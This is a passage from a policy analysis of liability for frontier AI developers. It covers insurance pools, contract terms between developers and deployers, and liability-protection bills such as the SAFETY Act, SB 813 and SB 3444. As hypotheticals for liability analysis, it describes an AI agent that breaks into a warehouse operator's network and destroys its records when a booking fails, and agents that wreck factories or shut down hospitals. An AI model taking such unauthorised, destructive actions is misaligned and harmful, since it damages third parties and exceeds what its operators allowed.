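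Friedman's exhaustion rule, which would make the responsible developer use its own assets first, would fix much of this. Alphabet and its insurer would pay the full $100 billion. A developer with $40 billion would pay all $40 billion, its insurer would add $1 billion and its rivals $50 billion, so victims would collect $91 billion. Changing the order of payment would give victims $30 billion more without raising anyone's premium limit. The best version of the scheme probably combines this rule with a fixed limit on what each rival owes.

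### Could the developers pay?

If press reports are roughly right, a $3.2 billion premium would be about 5 percent of OpenAI's or Anthropic's annual revenue, and a $10 billion premium about 15 percent. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relies on a single source. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year.

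A developer can also have high revenue but little money available to pay victims. Trout cites a report that OpenAI's 2024 projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. Developers could pay more easily over seven years, as reactor owners may after a large accident. A $10 billion premium would then cost about $1.4 billion a year, but victims would have to wait unless someone lent the money up front.

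Smaller developers couldn't pay a $10 billion premium. Trout put the Canadian developer Cohere's annualised revenue at about $100 million in mid-2025, so the premium would have been 100 years of revenue. The fund therefore needs a membership rule. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover a company with very large models if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. A similar rule would keep out companies that couldn't pay, but people harmed by those companies would then have no fund to claim from.

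### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Six developers would have to pay $10 billion each to raise $60 billion, while 95 could raise it by paying $632 million each. With only six members, one departure or bankruptcy would remove $10 billion, or 16 percent of the total, whereas losing one reactor lowers the nuclear cap by about 1 percent. Trout also warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could damage the whole industry's reputation. The remaining developers might then have to raise $10 billion each while losing customers and investors.

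Equal premiums suit nuclear power because the charge is per reactor, but AI developers have no comparable unit. Alphabet could easily pay a $10 billion bill that could destroy a start-up. Charging by revenue, however, would make Alphabet pay most of the cost of a reckless start-up's accident. Alphabet might then demand control over how that start-up trains its models, and the start-up would reasonably see this as a competitor trying to slow it down.

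AI systems also change much faster than reactors. As aashishreddy points out, nuclear insurers could study stable designs with physical limits on how they fail, and learn from earlier incidents. The essay suggests judging a developer's internal governance, monitoring and safeguards instead of a particular model. This is sensible because those practices should last longer than any one model, but nobody yet knows how much each of them reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

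A reactor accident mostly hurts people near the plant, but harm from AI could spread across many countries, as Tran warns. If half of the $100 billion loss fell abroad and foreign victims had equal rights to the fund, American victims would collect $30.5 billion of their $50 billion in losses.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, just as an owner can shut down a dangerous reactor, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. It also has no record of how people use those copies, so a presumption based on the developer's records wouldn't help victims.

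The Future of Life Institute would make a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by its open-weight model, or by models that others derive from it, for five years after release. The time limit makes the risk easier to insure, but copies of the model will still work after it expires. The developer would also have to stay in the fund for all five years, even if it stopped making models. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where San Onofre Unit 1 is closed but still belongs to the pool. However, a utility that closes a reactor can keep selling electricity, while an AI company that stops making models may have no income to pay a premium.

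## Dividing liability between AI developers and their customers

A business (the "deployer") that builds a product on a frontier model usually accepts the developer's standard contract. The contract limits what the developer owes the deployer and makes the deployer pay for some claims that third parties bring against the developer. These terms can shift most of the cost of a small accident to the deployer, but very little of the cost of a catastrophe, because few deployers could pay for one.

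### What the contracts contain

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version online in November 2026, limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". A customer that spent $200,000 in the past year could recover at most $200,000, and nothing for lost profits or data. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows.

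OpenAI uses a similar twelve-month limit in an agreement that took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on its developer forum. The limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) reports the same exceptions in a version dated 1 January 2026. Anthropic's limit has no such exception, although courts often refuse to enforce a limit on liability for deliberate harm. OpenAI's limit is much lower for merchants that supply it with product listings, at $1,000 under its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*.

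Both developers make customers responsible for checking a model's output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add a rule for its own agent products: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf."

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Exceptions to the limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
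| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Claims related to its inputs, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules | Claims related to its applications or content, or to uses that break the agreement |

Copyright is the one area where developers took on their customers' risk. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had all offered to cover copyright claims over their models' output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Businesses worried about such lawsuits, so the promise presumably helped sell the product. A promise to compensate strangers after an accident attracts fewer buyers, which may be why neither standard contract contains one.

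### An agent breaks into a stranger's network

Suppose a delivery company pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model and uses it to build an agent that books warehouse space. When a booking fails, the agent breaks into a warehouse operator's network to make the booking and destroys the operator's records. The operator loses $8 million. The delivery company can pay at most $5 million, including insurance, while the developer could pay the full amount.

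The warehouse operator has no contract with either company. It can sue the delivery company for giving the agent too much freedom, the developer for supplying a model that breaks into networks, or both. As explained earlier, a business may struggle to recover purely financial losses, but we assume here that courts would award the full $8 million.

If the operator wins against the developer, the developer can try to recover the money from its customer, the delivery company. OpenAI's terms require the delivery company to cover claims related to its applications, and the fee limit does not apply to that obligation. The developer could therefore demand $8 million and collect $5 million. The delivery company could reply that it never agreed to pay for OpenAI's negligence, since courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

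Under its terms, Anthropic would have to connect the claim to the customer's inputs or to a forbidden use. An instruction to book warehouse space is an input, but the model initiated the break-in without being instructed to. If an arbitrator decided that the claim was not about the instruction, Anthropic would bear the full $8 million.

The operator might instead win only against the delivery company, in which case it would collect $5 million. If the delivery company then made a claim against the developer, the fee limit would cap that claim at $200,000.

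None of these terms binds the warehouse operator, because it never agreed to them. But they can still hurt third parties indirectly. If the agent also damaged a second company, and that company sued the delivery company, the second company would be competing with the developer for the same $5 million.

Many victims may also be customers of the same developer, since three companies supply the models behind most AI deployments. The developer could then argue that the victim's own contract limits the claim. That argument should fail under the current terms, because the break-in was unrelated to the warehouse operator's own subscription. However, a developer could rewrite its terms to extend the limit to harm from other customers' agents, and legislators may want to rule that out in advance.

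### Three rules for the same loss

Developers and their customers could divide liability entirely through contracts like OpenAI's. Alternatively, the law could make the developer exclusively and strictly liable, as most countries do with the operator of a nuclear reactor.

The delivery company and the developer could also sign a reciprocal indemnity, as American railroads do. Each would bear its own losses regardless of who was at fault, so the delivery company would absorb its lost bookings and the developer would pay to investigate its model. The existing fee limits have nearly the same effect, because neither company can recover much from the other. But the contract would also have to assign responsibility for the warehouse operator's loss, which neither company suffered itself. In the table, we assume that the two companies split that loss equally.

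| Rule | Careless company | Developer pays | Delivery company pays | Warehouse operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | Developer | $3 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Contract alone | Delivery company | Nothing | $5 million | $3 million |
| Exclusive developer liability | Either | $8 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reciprocal indemnity | Either | $4 million | $4 million | Nothing |

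If the delivery company's carelessness led the agent to do $10 billion of harm, victims would collect only that company's $5 million under contract alone, or 0.05 percent of the harm. Exclusive liability would let them claim the full amount from the developer, the only company in the example that could pay a meaningful share of it.

### Which company takes precautions

Suppose the $8 million accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The developer could prevent it by monitoring this customer's agent, or the delivery company could do so by having an employee approve the agent's access to outside systems. Either precaution costs $45,000 a year and prevents an average of $80,000 of harm, so one of the companies should pay for it.

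- **Contract alone:** The delivery company saves $50,000 a year by preventing the accident, so it pays the employee. The developer would save at most $30,000, so it doesn't monitor the agent.
- **Exclusive developer liability:** The developer saves $80,000 and monitors the agent. The delivery company has no financial reason to protect the warehouse operator.
- **Reciprocal indemnity:** Each company saves $40,000, so neither acts alone, though they could agree to share the cost.

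The first result depends on how much the delivery company can pay. If it could pay only $4 million, taking the precaution would save each company at most $40,000 under contract alone, so neither would take it. An AI exclusion in the delivery company's insurance policy could easily leave it able to pay that little.

The case for developer liability is stronger when changing the model can reduce the risk, because one change protects every customer. If 1,000 customers faced the same risk, a $50 million change would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year. The developer would save $80 million under exclusive liability but at most $30 million under contract alone. The customers would save the rest, but they can't change the model.

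A weakness of exclusive liability is that some accidents are the customer's fault. A delivery company might give its agent every password it has and ignore the developer's warnings. The developer could charge that customer more or cut it off, but only if it noticed the misuse in time. A law could also let developers recover money from customers who deliberately misuse a model, just as India's new nuclear law allows recovery from anyone who deliberately causes an accident.

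### Lawsuits and insurance

Dividing liability by contract alone probably produces the most litigation. The warehouse operator has to find out which company was careless while each blames the other. The developer and its customer may then fight over the indemnity in private arbitration, which both OpenAI and Anthropic require. The developer and its customer also each need insurance for much the same loss.

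Exclusive liability means one defendant and one policy, but it also sends all the claims to the same insurer. If a single fault caused an $8 million accident at each of 1,000 customers, the developer would owe $8 billion. Private insurers might cover $300 million to $500 million of that, or about 4 to 6 percent.

A reciprocal indemnity mostly ends the dispute between an AI developer and its customer over how to split a loss, and each company can insure a known share. A warehouse operator suing them for that loss would still have to prove that at least one of them was liable.

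### How much freedom to give the contracts

Weil and Arnold, who are not speaking for their employer, LawAI, would let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves largely as they choose, which they think would prevent excessive litigation. They make an exception for harm to third parties. They also want public evaluations of AI systems, partly so that companies can use indemnities to allocate costs more efficiently. They would therefore presumably let a delivery company agree to reimburse its AI developer, provided that the warehouse operator could still sue.

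The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". OpenAI's terms are good evidence for this, since they require customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to their applications. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from its customers, which is weaker evidence.

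The institute would exempt deployers from the bill's strict liability and void any contract that requires someone else to indemnify a frontier developer. This protects deployers less than nuclear channelling protects suppliers, because the bill leaves existing negligence claims in place. Victims could still sue a deployer that ignored obvious warnings.

The disagreement depends largely on how much customers know. A bank that negotiates its own contract can ask for test results and a lower price in return for taking more risk. A small delivery company that accepts standard terms online cannot judge how likely its AI agent is to break into a network. Weil and Arnold's argument holds for the bank, but they concede that efficient contracts need good information, which the delivery company lacks.

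For catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute has the better argument, because indemnifying the developer would bankrupt a small business and save the developer almost nothing.

### Bills that would void some of these terms

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would restrict contracts between AI developers and deployers, regardless of the size of the accident. These contracts could not waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by an AI system, and courts could not enforce a term that did. The same rule would apply to the standard terms that developers and deployers give their users.

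Compulsory arbitration would probably be unenforceable, at least for claims under the bill. It is harder to predict whether the twelve-month fee limit would be enforceable, because the bill does not define "unreasonably". A court might reject a $200,000 limit on a small customer's $8 million claim but accept the same limit if a bank had negotiated it in exchange for a discount.

The restriction also does not mention indemnities that customers owe to developers. OpenAI could argue that its indemnity limits nobody's liability, since the warehouse operator still gets its money. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this argument by voiding such indemnities.

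The AI LEAD Act would usually protect a deployer that had neither substantially modified the AI system nor deliberately misused it. If the developer was in the lawsuit and could pay, the court would have to dismiss the deployer on request. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed.

This rule gives businesses a good reason to avoid developers that couldn't pay for an accident. It could also ruin a delivery company whose AI developer went bankrupt after a catastrophe. The bill would let the company seek reimbursement from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt developer may be worth very little.

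It is also unclear whether the warehouse operator could sue under the bill. The headings of its liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A harmed business might have to rely on state law.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that it too would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) instead describes a ban on "unconscionable" limitations. The difference could matter because courts usually reserve "unconscionable" for very one-sided terms. The AI LEAD Act uses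 "unconscionable" in its heading and "unreasonably" in the rule itself, which may explain the two law firms' different wording.

Barnes & Thornburg adds that Blackburn's draft would impose joint and several liability when both companies contributed to the harm. Normally this lets a victim collect the full amount from either one. The warehouse operator could then collect $8 million from the developer even if the delivery company was mostly to blame. The AI LEAD Act uses the same phrase but applies it only to the portion of harm each company caused, which seems to prevent the victim from collecting the full amount from either one.

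### When there is no paying customer

Open-weight models are often free, so a liability cap based on fees would be zero. The developer can attach a licence that disclaims liability, but the licence binds at most the people who accept it. An indemnity is also of little use when the developer doesn't know who its users are.

If the delivery company had built its agent on a free model, the warehouse operator could still sue both companies. The developer realistically couldn't recover the money from an anonymous user, and it would have collected no fees to pay for insurance. It would also have nobody to sign a reciprocal indemnity with. Exclusive developer liability could still apply, but the developer couldn't monitor the agent or cut off a reckless user. Deployers' own liability for negligence therefore matters more for open-weight models than for models that run on the developer's servers.

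Users often retrain AI models for new purposes, which makes it harder to decide who the developer is. Under the AI LEAD Act, the original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A company that publishes a model and invites people to retrain it has arguably authorised almost any change, so it could remain liable for versions it has never seen.

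The Future of Life Institute proposes holding every frontier developer in the chain jointly and severally liable for a catastrophe, then dividing the cost among them according to how much each contributed. Victims could collect from the richest of these developers without first working out whose training caused the failure. That developer would have to recover the others' shares and would bear any they couldn't pay.

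## Liability protection in exchange for compliance

A law can limit what people outside a contract recover from an AI developer after an accident, which the developer's contract with its customer can't do. Legislators in Washington, California and Illinois have proposed reducing what developers owe if they publish safety reports or obtain certificates for their models. The United States has offered a similar exchange to sellers of anti-terrorism products since 2002.

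### The SAFETY Act

If terrorists got a bomb past a detector at a stadium, the victims might sue the detector's manufacturer for far more than it ever earned from selling detectors. Congress passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act, so that this risk wouldn't keep useful products off the market. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs* describe two levels of protection for sellers whose products pass the department's review.

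The lower level, designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of liability insurance the department requires. The seller has to buy that insurance and show through testing or earlier use that the product works. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the department can't require more insurance than is reasonably available at prices that don't unreasonably distort the product's price.

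The higher level, certification, requires the department to examine the product's design and conclude that the product is safe and will perform as intended. Courts then presume that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Victims can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department, so a seller that was merely careless owes nothing.

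If the stadium bomb caused $500 million of harm and the manufacturer had to carry $50 million of insurance, designation would limit the victims to a tenth of their losses. Certification would probably leave them with nothing from the manufacturer. They also couldn't sue the stadium for the detector's failure, because the department reads the law as allowing such suits only against the seller. Any award shrinks by whatever a victim receives from other sources, so a widow with $1 million of losses and $400,000 of life insurance could recover at most $600,000.

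The same formula would give frontier developers a very low cap. If insurers offered a developer only $500 million of cover, it would owe at most that much for a $10 billion accident, even if it could pay the rest from one year's profits. On the invented safety curve used earlier, a cap this low reduces safety spending to zero, so the government's review would be the only thing keeping the developer careful.

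### Twenty years of applications

The Department of Homeland Security says it usually decides on a complete application within 120 days. A designation normally lasts five years, but anything a customer installs during that time keeps its protection for as long as it stays in use. A seller that significantly changes its product must notify the department, which can extend the protection to the new version or tell the seller to undo the change.

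Few companies took part at first. The Department of Homeland Security's *SAFETY Act Application Kit* reports six designations in the first 16 months, then more than 90 approvals after the department began to improve the process. Route Fifty's *Caught in the act* (2005) describes complaints that the application was burdensome. It also cites a 2004 survey by a defence industry association, in which a quarter of responding companies had passed up chances to bid for contracts because the protection would have come too late. The department had made 240 awards by the end of 2008, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). About a decade later the total passed 1,000, which HSToday called "a testament to the success of the program". The department was still approving products in September 2026, according to its *Approved Technologies*.

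These numbers show that sellers like the protection, but not that the products depended on it. The statute directs the department to consider whether a product would probably stay off the market without protection. But in February 2026 the department approved the security programme at Wrigley Field, the Chicago Cubs' baseball stadium, according to an earlier version of the department's list. The Cubs would surely have guarded their stadium anyway. The survey is better evidence that protection affects what companies sell, though the companies had an interest in saying so.

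Some AI products already qualify. In November 2025 the department approved IntelliSee, which uses deep learning to spot guns in security footage. A general-purpose model wouldn't qualify, because the law covers only technology designed specifically to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. A filter that stops a model from helping to make weapons might qualify, but its seller would get no protection after an accident, such as an AI agent mistakenly shutting down a hospital.

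### The Las Vegas shooting

The SAFETY Act applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. This requirement became important after a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 58 people at a concert below in October 2017. More than 4,400 claimants sued MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel. MGM argued that victims could sue only the concert's security contractor, because the contractor had a SAFETY Act certification, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson.

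The department had not designated the shooting as terrorism, as reported in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, which quoted a lawyer who called the case the first test of the law and thought MGM was wrong. MGM's lawyers replied that the Secretary wasn't the only person who could make that decision, according to The Nevada Independent. This argument looks weak, because the statute defines terrorism as an act that the Secretary has determined meets its requirements.

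In October 2019 MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, most of it from its insurers, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. If MGM's argument had succeeded, the victims would have had to sue a contractor presumed by law not to be liable. A large sum therefore depended on a designation that the government still had not made two years after the attack. An AI law with a similar trigger would leave victims, developers and insurers just as unsure of their positions until an official decided, probably under heavy political pressure.

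### California's first version

The original version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, offered near-immunity in exchange for certification. The state's attorney general would choose private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a full defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The bill did not require insurance, and victims could collect nothing from a certified company that had been careless.

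The defence also covered the businesses and people who used the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither that company nor the developer. Customers would also have a reason not to look for problems, since what they found might help prove intent.

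The committee thought competition among certifiers would make this worse. Certifiers earn fees from developers, who would prefer the certifier with the easiest test. The attorney general could cancel a certifier's designation but couldn't change its plan for judging models. Each certifier would also audit its own independence. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of groups were qualified.

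A coalition of advocacy groups also objected that the defence depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. A developer would therefore keep its protection while the certifier was still deciding whether to withdraw the certificate, and even while the attorney general was taking action against the certifier.

Supporters, including academics and AI experts from civil society, replied that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. That is plausible, and it is a reason to let specialists write the standards, but not a reason to shield companies that meet them from liability.

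The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn money from lawsuits, made the most persuasive objection. Courts already let a defendant argue that it followed good safety standards, so meeting the certifiers' standards would help a developer in court without any new law if those standards were good. Victims shouldn't lose their claims because a developer met bad standards.

Business groups weren't satisfied either. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill didn't define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies. Their opposition suggests that even near-immunity may not persuade companies to accept a certifier they don't trust, although frontier developers might have judged the offer differently.

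### From immunity to no protection

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Businesses that used the model would lose all protection. Under the committee's amendments, the attorney general would also have to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans.

The presumption would have given developers very little protection. Victims could have overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and in an ordinary negligence case they already have to produce evidence of carelessness. The presumption would not have protected developers at all against a strict liability claim.

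Legislators later removed the presumption and rewrote the bill around a new state commission, which they then dropped too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The official summary of the law does not mention liability protection.

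The law may therefore show whether developers will pay for outside verification without a legal reward. The Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to motivate them.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois legislators considered a stronger protection with easier conditions. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would owe nothing for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It also has to happen in one of two ways:

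- somebody uses the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model acts without meaningful human involvement and does something that would be a crime if a person did it

The developer would have to publish two documents. The first is a safety protocol that explains how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would concern it, and how it would respond to them. The second is a report on each new model that summarizes the test results. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, and it could skip both documents if it didn't foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

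The bill sets no quality standard for the protocol, so a developer could write and publish a very lenient test, pass it and qualify for protection. The developer has to follow the protocol only until it releases the model. If it promised to monitor for dangerous use after release and then dismissed the monitoring staff, it would still meet the publication conditions, though victims could cite the dismissals as evidence of recklessness.

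Recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence because it generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, whereas a negligent company may only have failed to notice the risk. The published documents could help victims prove recklessness, because a developer that describes a danger in its own report can hardly deny knowing about it. But this gives developers a reason to write vague reports and avoid tests that might produce alarming results, which defeats the purpose of making them publish.

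A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety and security requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, whether or not they pass. The drafting is loose, because a developer that takes either route counts as having complied with the whole subsection, including the part about intent and recklessness. A court would probably apply this only to the publication conditions, but a developer's lawyers would certainly argue that it covers intent and recklessness too.

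### More harm, less liability

Under SB 3444, a developer can owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a careless developer's agent breaks into factories on its own initiative and wrecks their machinery. If the damage is $900 million, the developer may owe all of it under ordinary law, but if it is $1.1 billion, the developer owes nothing. After a $900 million accident, the developer would therefore have a reason to argue that the damage was worse than the victims claimed.

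Under a liability cap, a developer would never owe less for a larger accident, as it could under SB 3444. The bill removes the financial reason to take ordinary care against the harms it covers.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026), which cites a report in Wired. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a change of approach for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, who told Wired that the bill had a slim chance of passing. His group had polled people in Illinois, and 90 percent opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question didn't mention what companies would do in return, so the poll probably overstates opposition to liability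 protection in exchange for compliance.

Wisor's prediction has been correct so far. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, its last recorded action according to BillTrack50 (2026). Illinois bills that miss a deadline usually end up there.

Governor JB Pritzker instead signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Daily Herald reported that it resembles the laws in California and New York but adds annual outside audits, which no other state requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, which is good evidence that a state can get large developers to accept audits without SB 3444's immunity. The companies may have accepted audits partly because they were already preparing to comply with the California and New York laws.

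### The RISE Act

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make developers immune from liability for their models' errors when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use the models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to explain the model's known weaknesses and keep the documents up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

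The theory is that a professional who knows a model's weaknesses can check its work, and remains liable for using it badly. If a structural engineer relies on a model's calculation and a roof collapses, the engineer should have caught the mistake. This makes more sense than SB 3444, where no professional checks the model's work before it harms someone. But it depends on the professional being able to pay, and an engineer with $5 million of insurance couldn't pay for a $200 million collapse. This approach would also have little effect on catastrophes caused by runaway agents or terrorists, since neither involves a professional serving a client.

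### What each exchange asks for and gives

The next table compares these schemes. The last column applies each one to the $10 billion accident from the beginning, in which an agent shuts down hospitals, factories and power companies. The assumptions are that the scheme covers the accident and that ordinary law would otherwise make a negligent developer pay in full. The developer is negligent but not reckless, could pay the full amount, and can buy $500 million of insurance.

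| Scheme | What the company must do | Who checks | What it gets | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act designation | Show that the product works, buy insurance | Government | Cap equal to the required insurance | $500 million |
| SAFETY Act certification | The same, plus a safety review | Government | Near-immunity | Nothing |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Obtain a certificate | Private certifier | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct | Nothing |
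| SB 813, amended in 2025 | Obtain a certificate | Private certifier under state rules | Presumption of due care | $10 billion, if victims prove carelessness |
| SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report | Nobody | Immunity, except for intent or recklessness | Nothing |
| RISE Act | Publish documents about the model | Nobody | Immunity for errors in professionals' work | Nothing |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | No conditions | Nobody | No protection | $10 billion, even if it was careful |

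The requirements for liability protection vary widely. Under the SAFETY Act, a seller of bomb detectors has to pass a government review and buy insurance to get a liability cap, while SB 3444 would give a frontier developer immunity in exchange for two documents it wrote itself. Only the SAFETY Act guarantees any money for victims, but certification under the act largely removes that guarantee.

### When immunity could make developers safer

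A strict standard could still make the exchange worthwhile. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, a developer with $40 billion in assets and no insurance spends $139 million a year on safety, when $322 million would be best for society. Suppose a certifier can verify safety spending, and the law gives certified developers full immunity.

| Rule | Safety spending per year | Developer's yearly cost | Chance of accident per year | Expected uncompensated loss per year |
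|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $139 million | $339 million | 0.50% | $300 million |
| Immunity, strict certifier | $322 million | $322 million | 0.20% | $200 million |
| Immunity, lenient certifier | $50 million | $50 million | 0.78% | $779 million |

The developer would choose the strict standard because complying costs $17 million a year less than facing liability. The public's expected loss would also be smaller, since accidents would be less than half as likely. If an accident did happen, however, victims would collect nothing instead of $40 billion.

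The lenient standard is much worse than ordinary liability, but the developer would strongly prefer it. The developer would save $272 million a year by finding a certifier that asked for $50 million instead of $322 million. The risk that certifiers will compete to be lenient, which worried the Judiciary Committee, therefore matters more than any other detail of the scheme.

Full immunity is also a bigger reward than the developer needs to seek certification. If certified developers remained liable up to a cap of $8 billion, the strict standard would cost this developer about $338 million a year, still slightly less than going without a certificate. Victims could claim up to $8 billion. If the state can require the safety spending, as Illinois now requires audits, it doesn't need to offer any liability protection. The developer would pay about $402 million a year, and victims could still claim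 its $40 billion.

### Can anybody write the standard?

The SAFETY Act works for products with purposes narrow enough to test them against. An applicant with a bomb detector can report how often it finds explosives and how often it gives false alarms. For some types of product, the Department of Homeland Security has set performance standards in advance, which makes approval quicker.

Nobody can test a general-purpose model completely, because people use it for millions of tasks. A certifier could measure some dangers, such as how much a model helps a beginner with a biological weapon, or how often an agent leaves its assigned environment. But the Judiciary Committee argued that no certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex system that keeps changing. A certificate that covered only tested dangers would be more accurate, and the law could limit the protection to those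 dangers. A developer whose model passed a biological weapons test would remain fully liable if the model crashed a stock market.

The standard could instead require the conduct expected of a careful developer, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These rules are easier to check and would go out of date more slowly. But they are also easier to satisfy only on paper, and the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about undefined terms applies most strongly to them.

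A 120-day review is tolerable for a vehicle barrier but too slow for a model that its developer changes every few weeks. The SAFETY Act's lifetime protection would also be dangerous for AI, because a company could keep using an old model for years after researchers found a serious flaw in it. SB 813's original rule was better here because it required the model to be certified at the time of the injury.

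### When a compliant model causes harm

If a certified model shut down hospitals, immunity would prevent a court from considering whether the certification standard was adequate. In the tugboat case, a judge could find that a whole industry's customary precautions fell short. Under the first version of SB 813, a similar argument about the certification standard would have failed as soon as the developer produced its certificate. The certifier might lose its designation, but the bill gave victims no claim against the certifier.

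Lawsuits also uncover information, because victims' lawyers can demand internal emails and test results. These may reveal a mistake that other developers are making too. Immunity would end most such cases before lawyers obtained these records, so the government would need its own power to investigate accidents. None of the immunity bills in the table would create an accident investigator like the one for plane crashes.

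Kierans and colleagues favour certification with limited liability. A good reason to prefer this to full immunity is that a cap or a weak presumption still lets a court examine what happened. Weil and Arnold would go further and keep liability intact, because a developer that can still lose money has a reason to exceed the standard when it finds a danger the certifier missed.

### Strict liability instead of an exchange

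The Future of Life Institute rejects the exchange. Its model bill classifies training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category under which a demolition firm must pay for damage to neighbouring buildings even if it took reasonable care. According to the bill's findings, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and a few companies profit from creating it. If those findings are right, a developer's good practice doesn't justify making its victims bear the loss.

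The bill's thresholds for deaths and property damage are almost the same as those in SB 3444, but it increases the developer's liability for harm above them, whereas SB 3444 removes it. Victims could also sue in court despite any arbitration clause, and would have six years to do so from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. They would keep their existing claims for negligence and product defects, so a developer would gain nothing by making an accident severe enough to cross the threshold.

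Strict liability rewards a developer for any precaution that works, although supporters of an exchange could reply that it gives no credit for compliance itself. It also doesn't reward useless paperwork, which is an advantage over SB 3444.

The bill's main weakness is that it doesn't require developers to be able to pay damages, so the victims of a start-up with few assets could still go largely uncompensated. State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit if the accident disrupted critical infrastructure. Unless courts gave victims priority, those penalties would reduce the money available to compensate them. Adding the SAFETY Act's insurance requirement, without its liability cap, would improve the bill considerably.

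### One state's protection in a national accident

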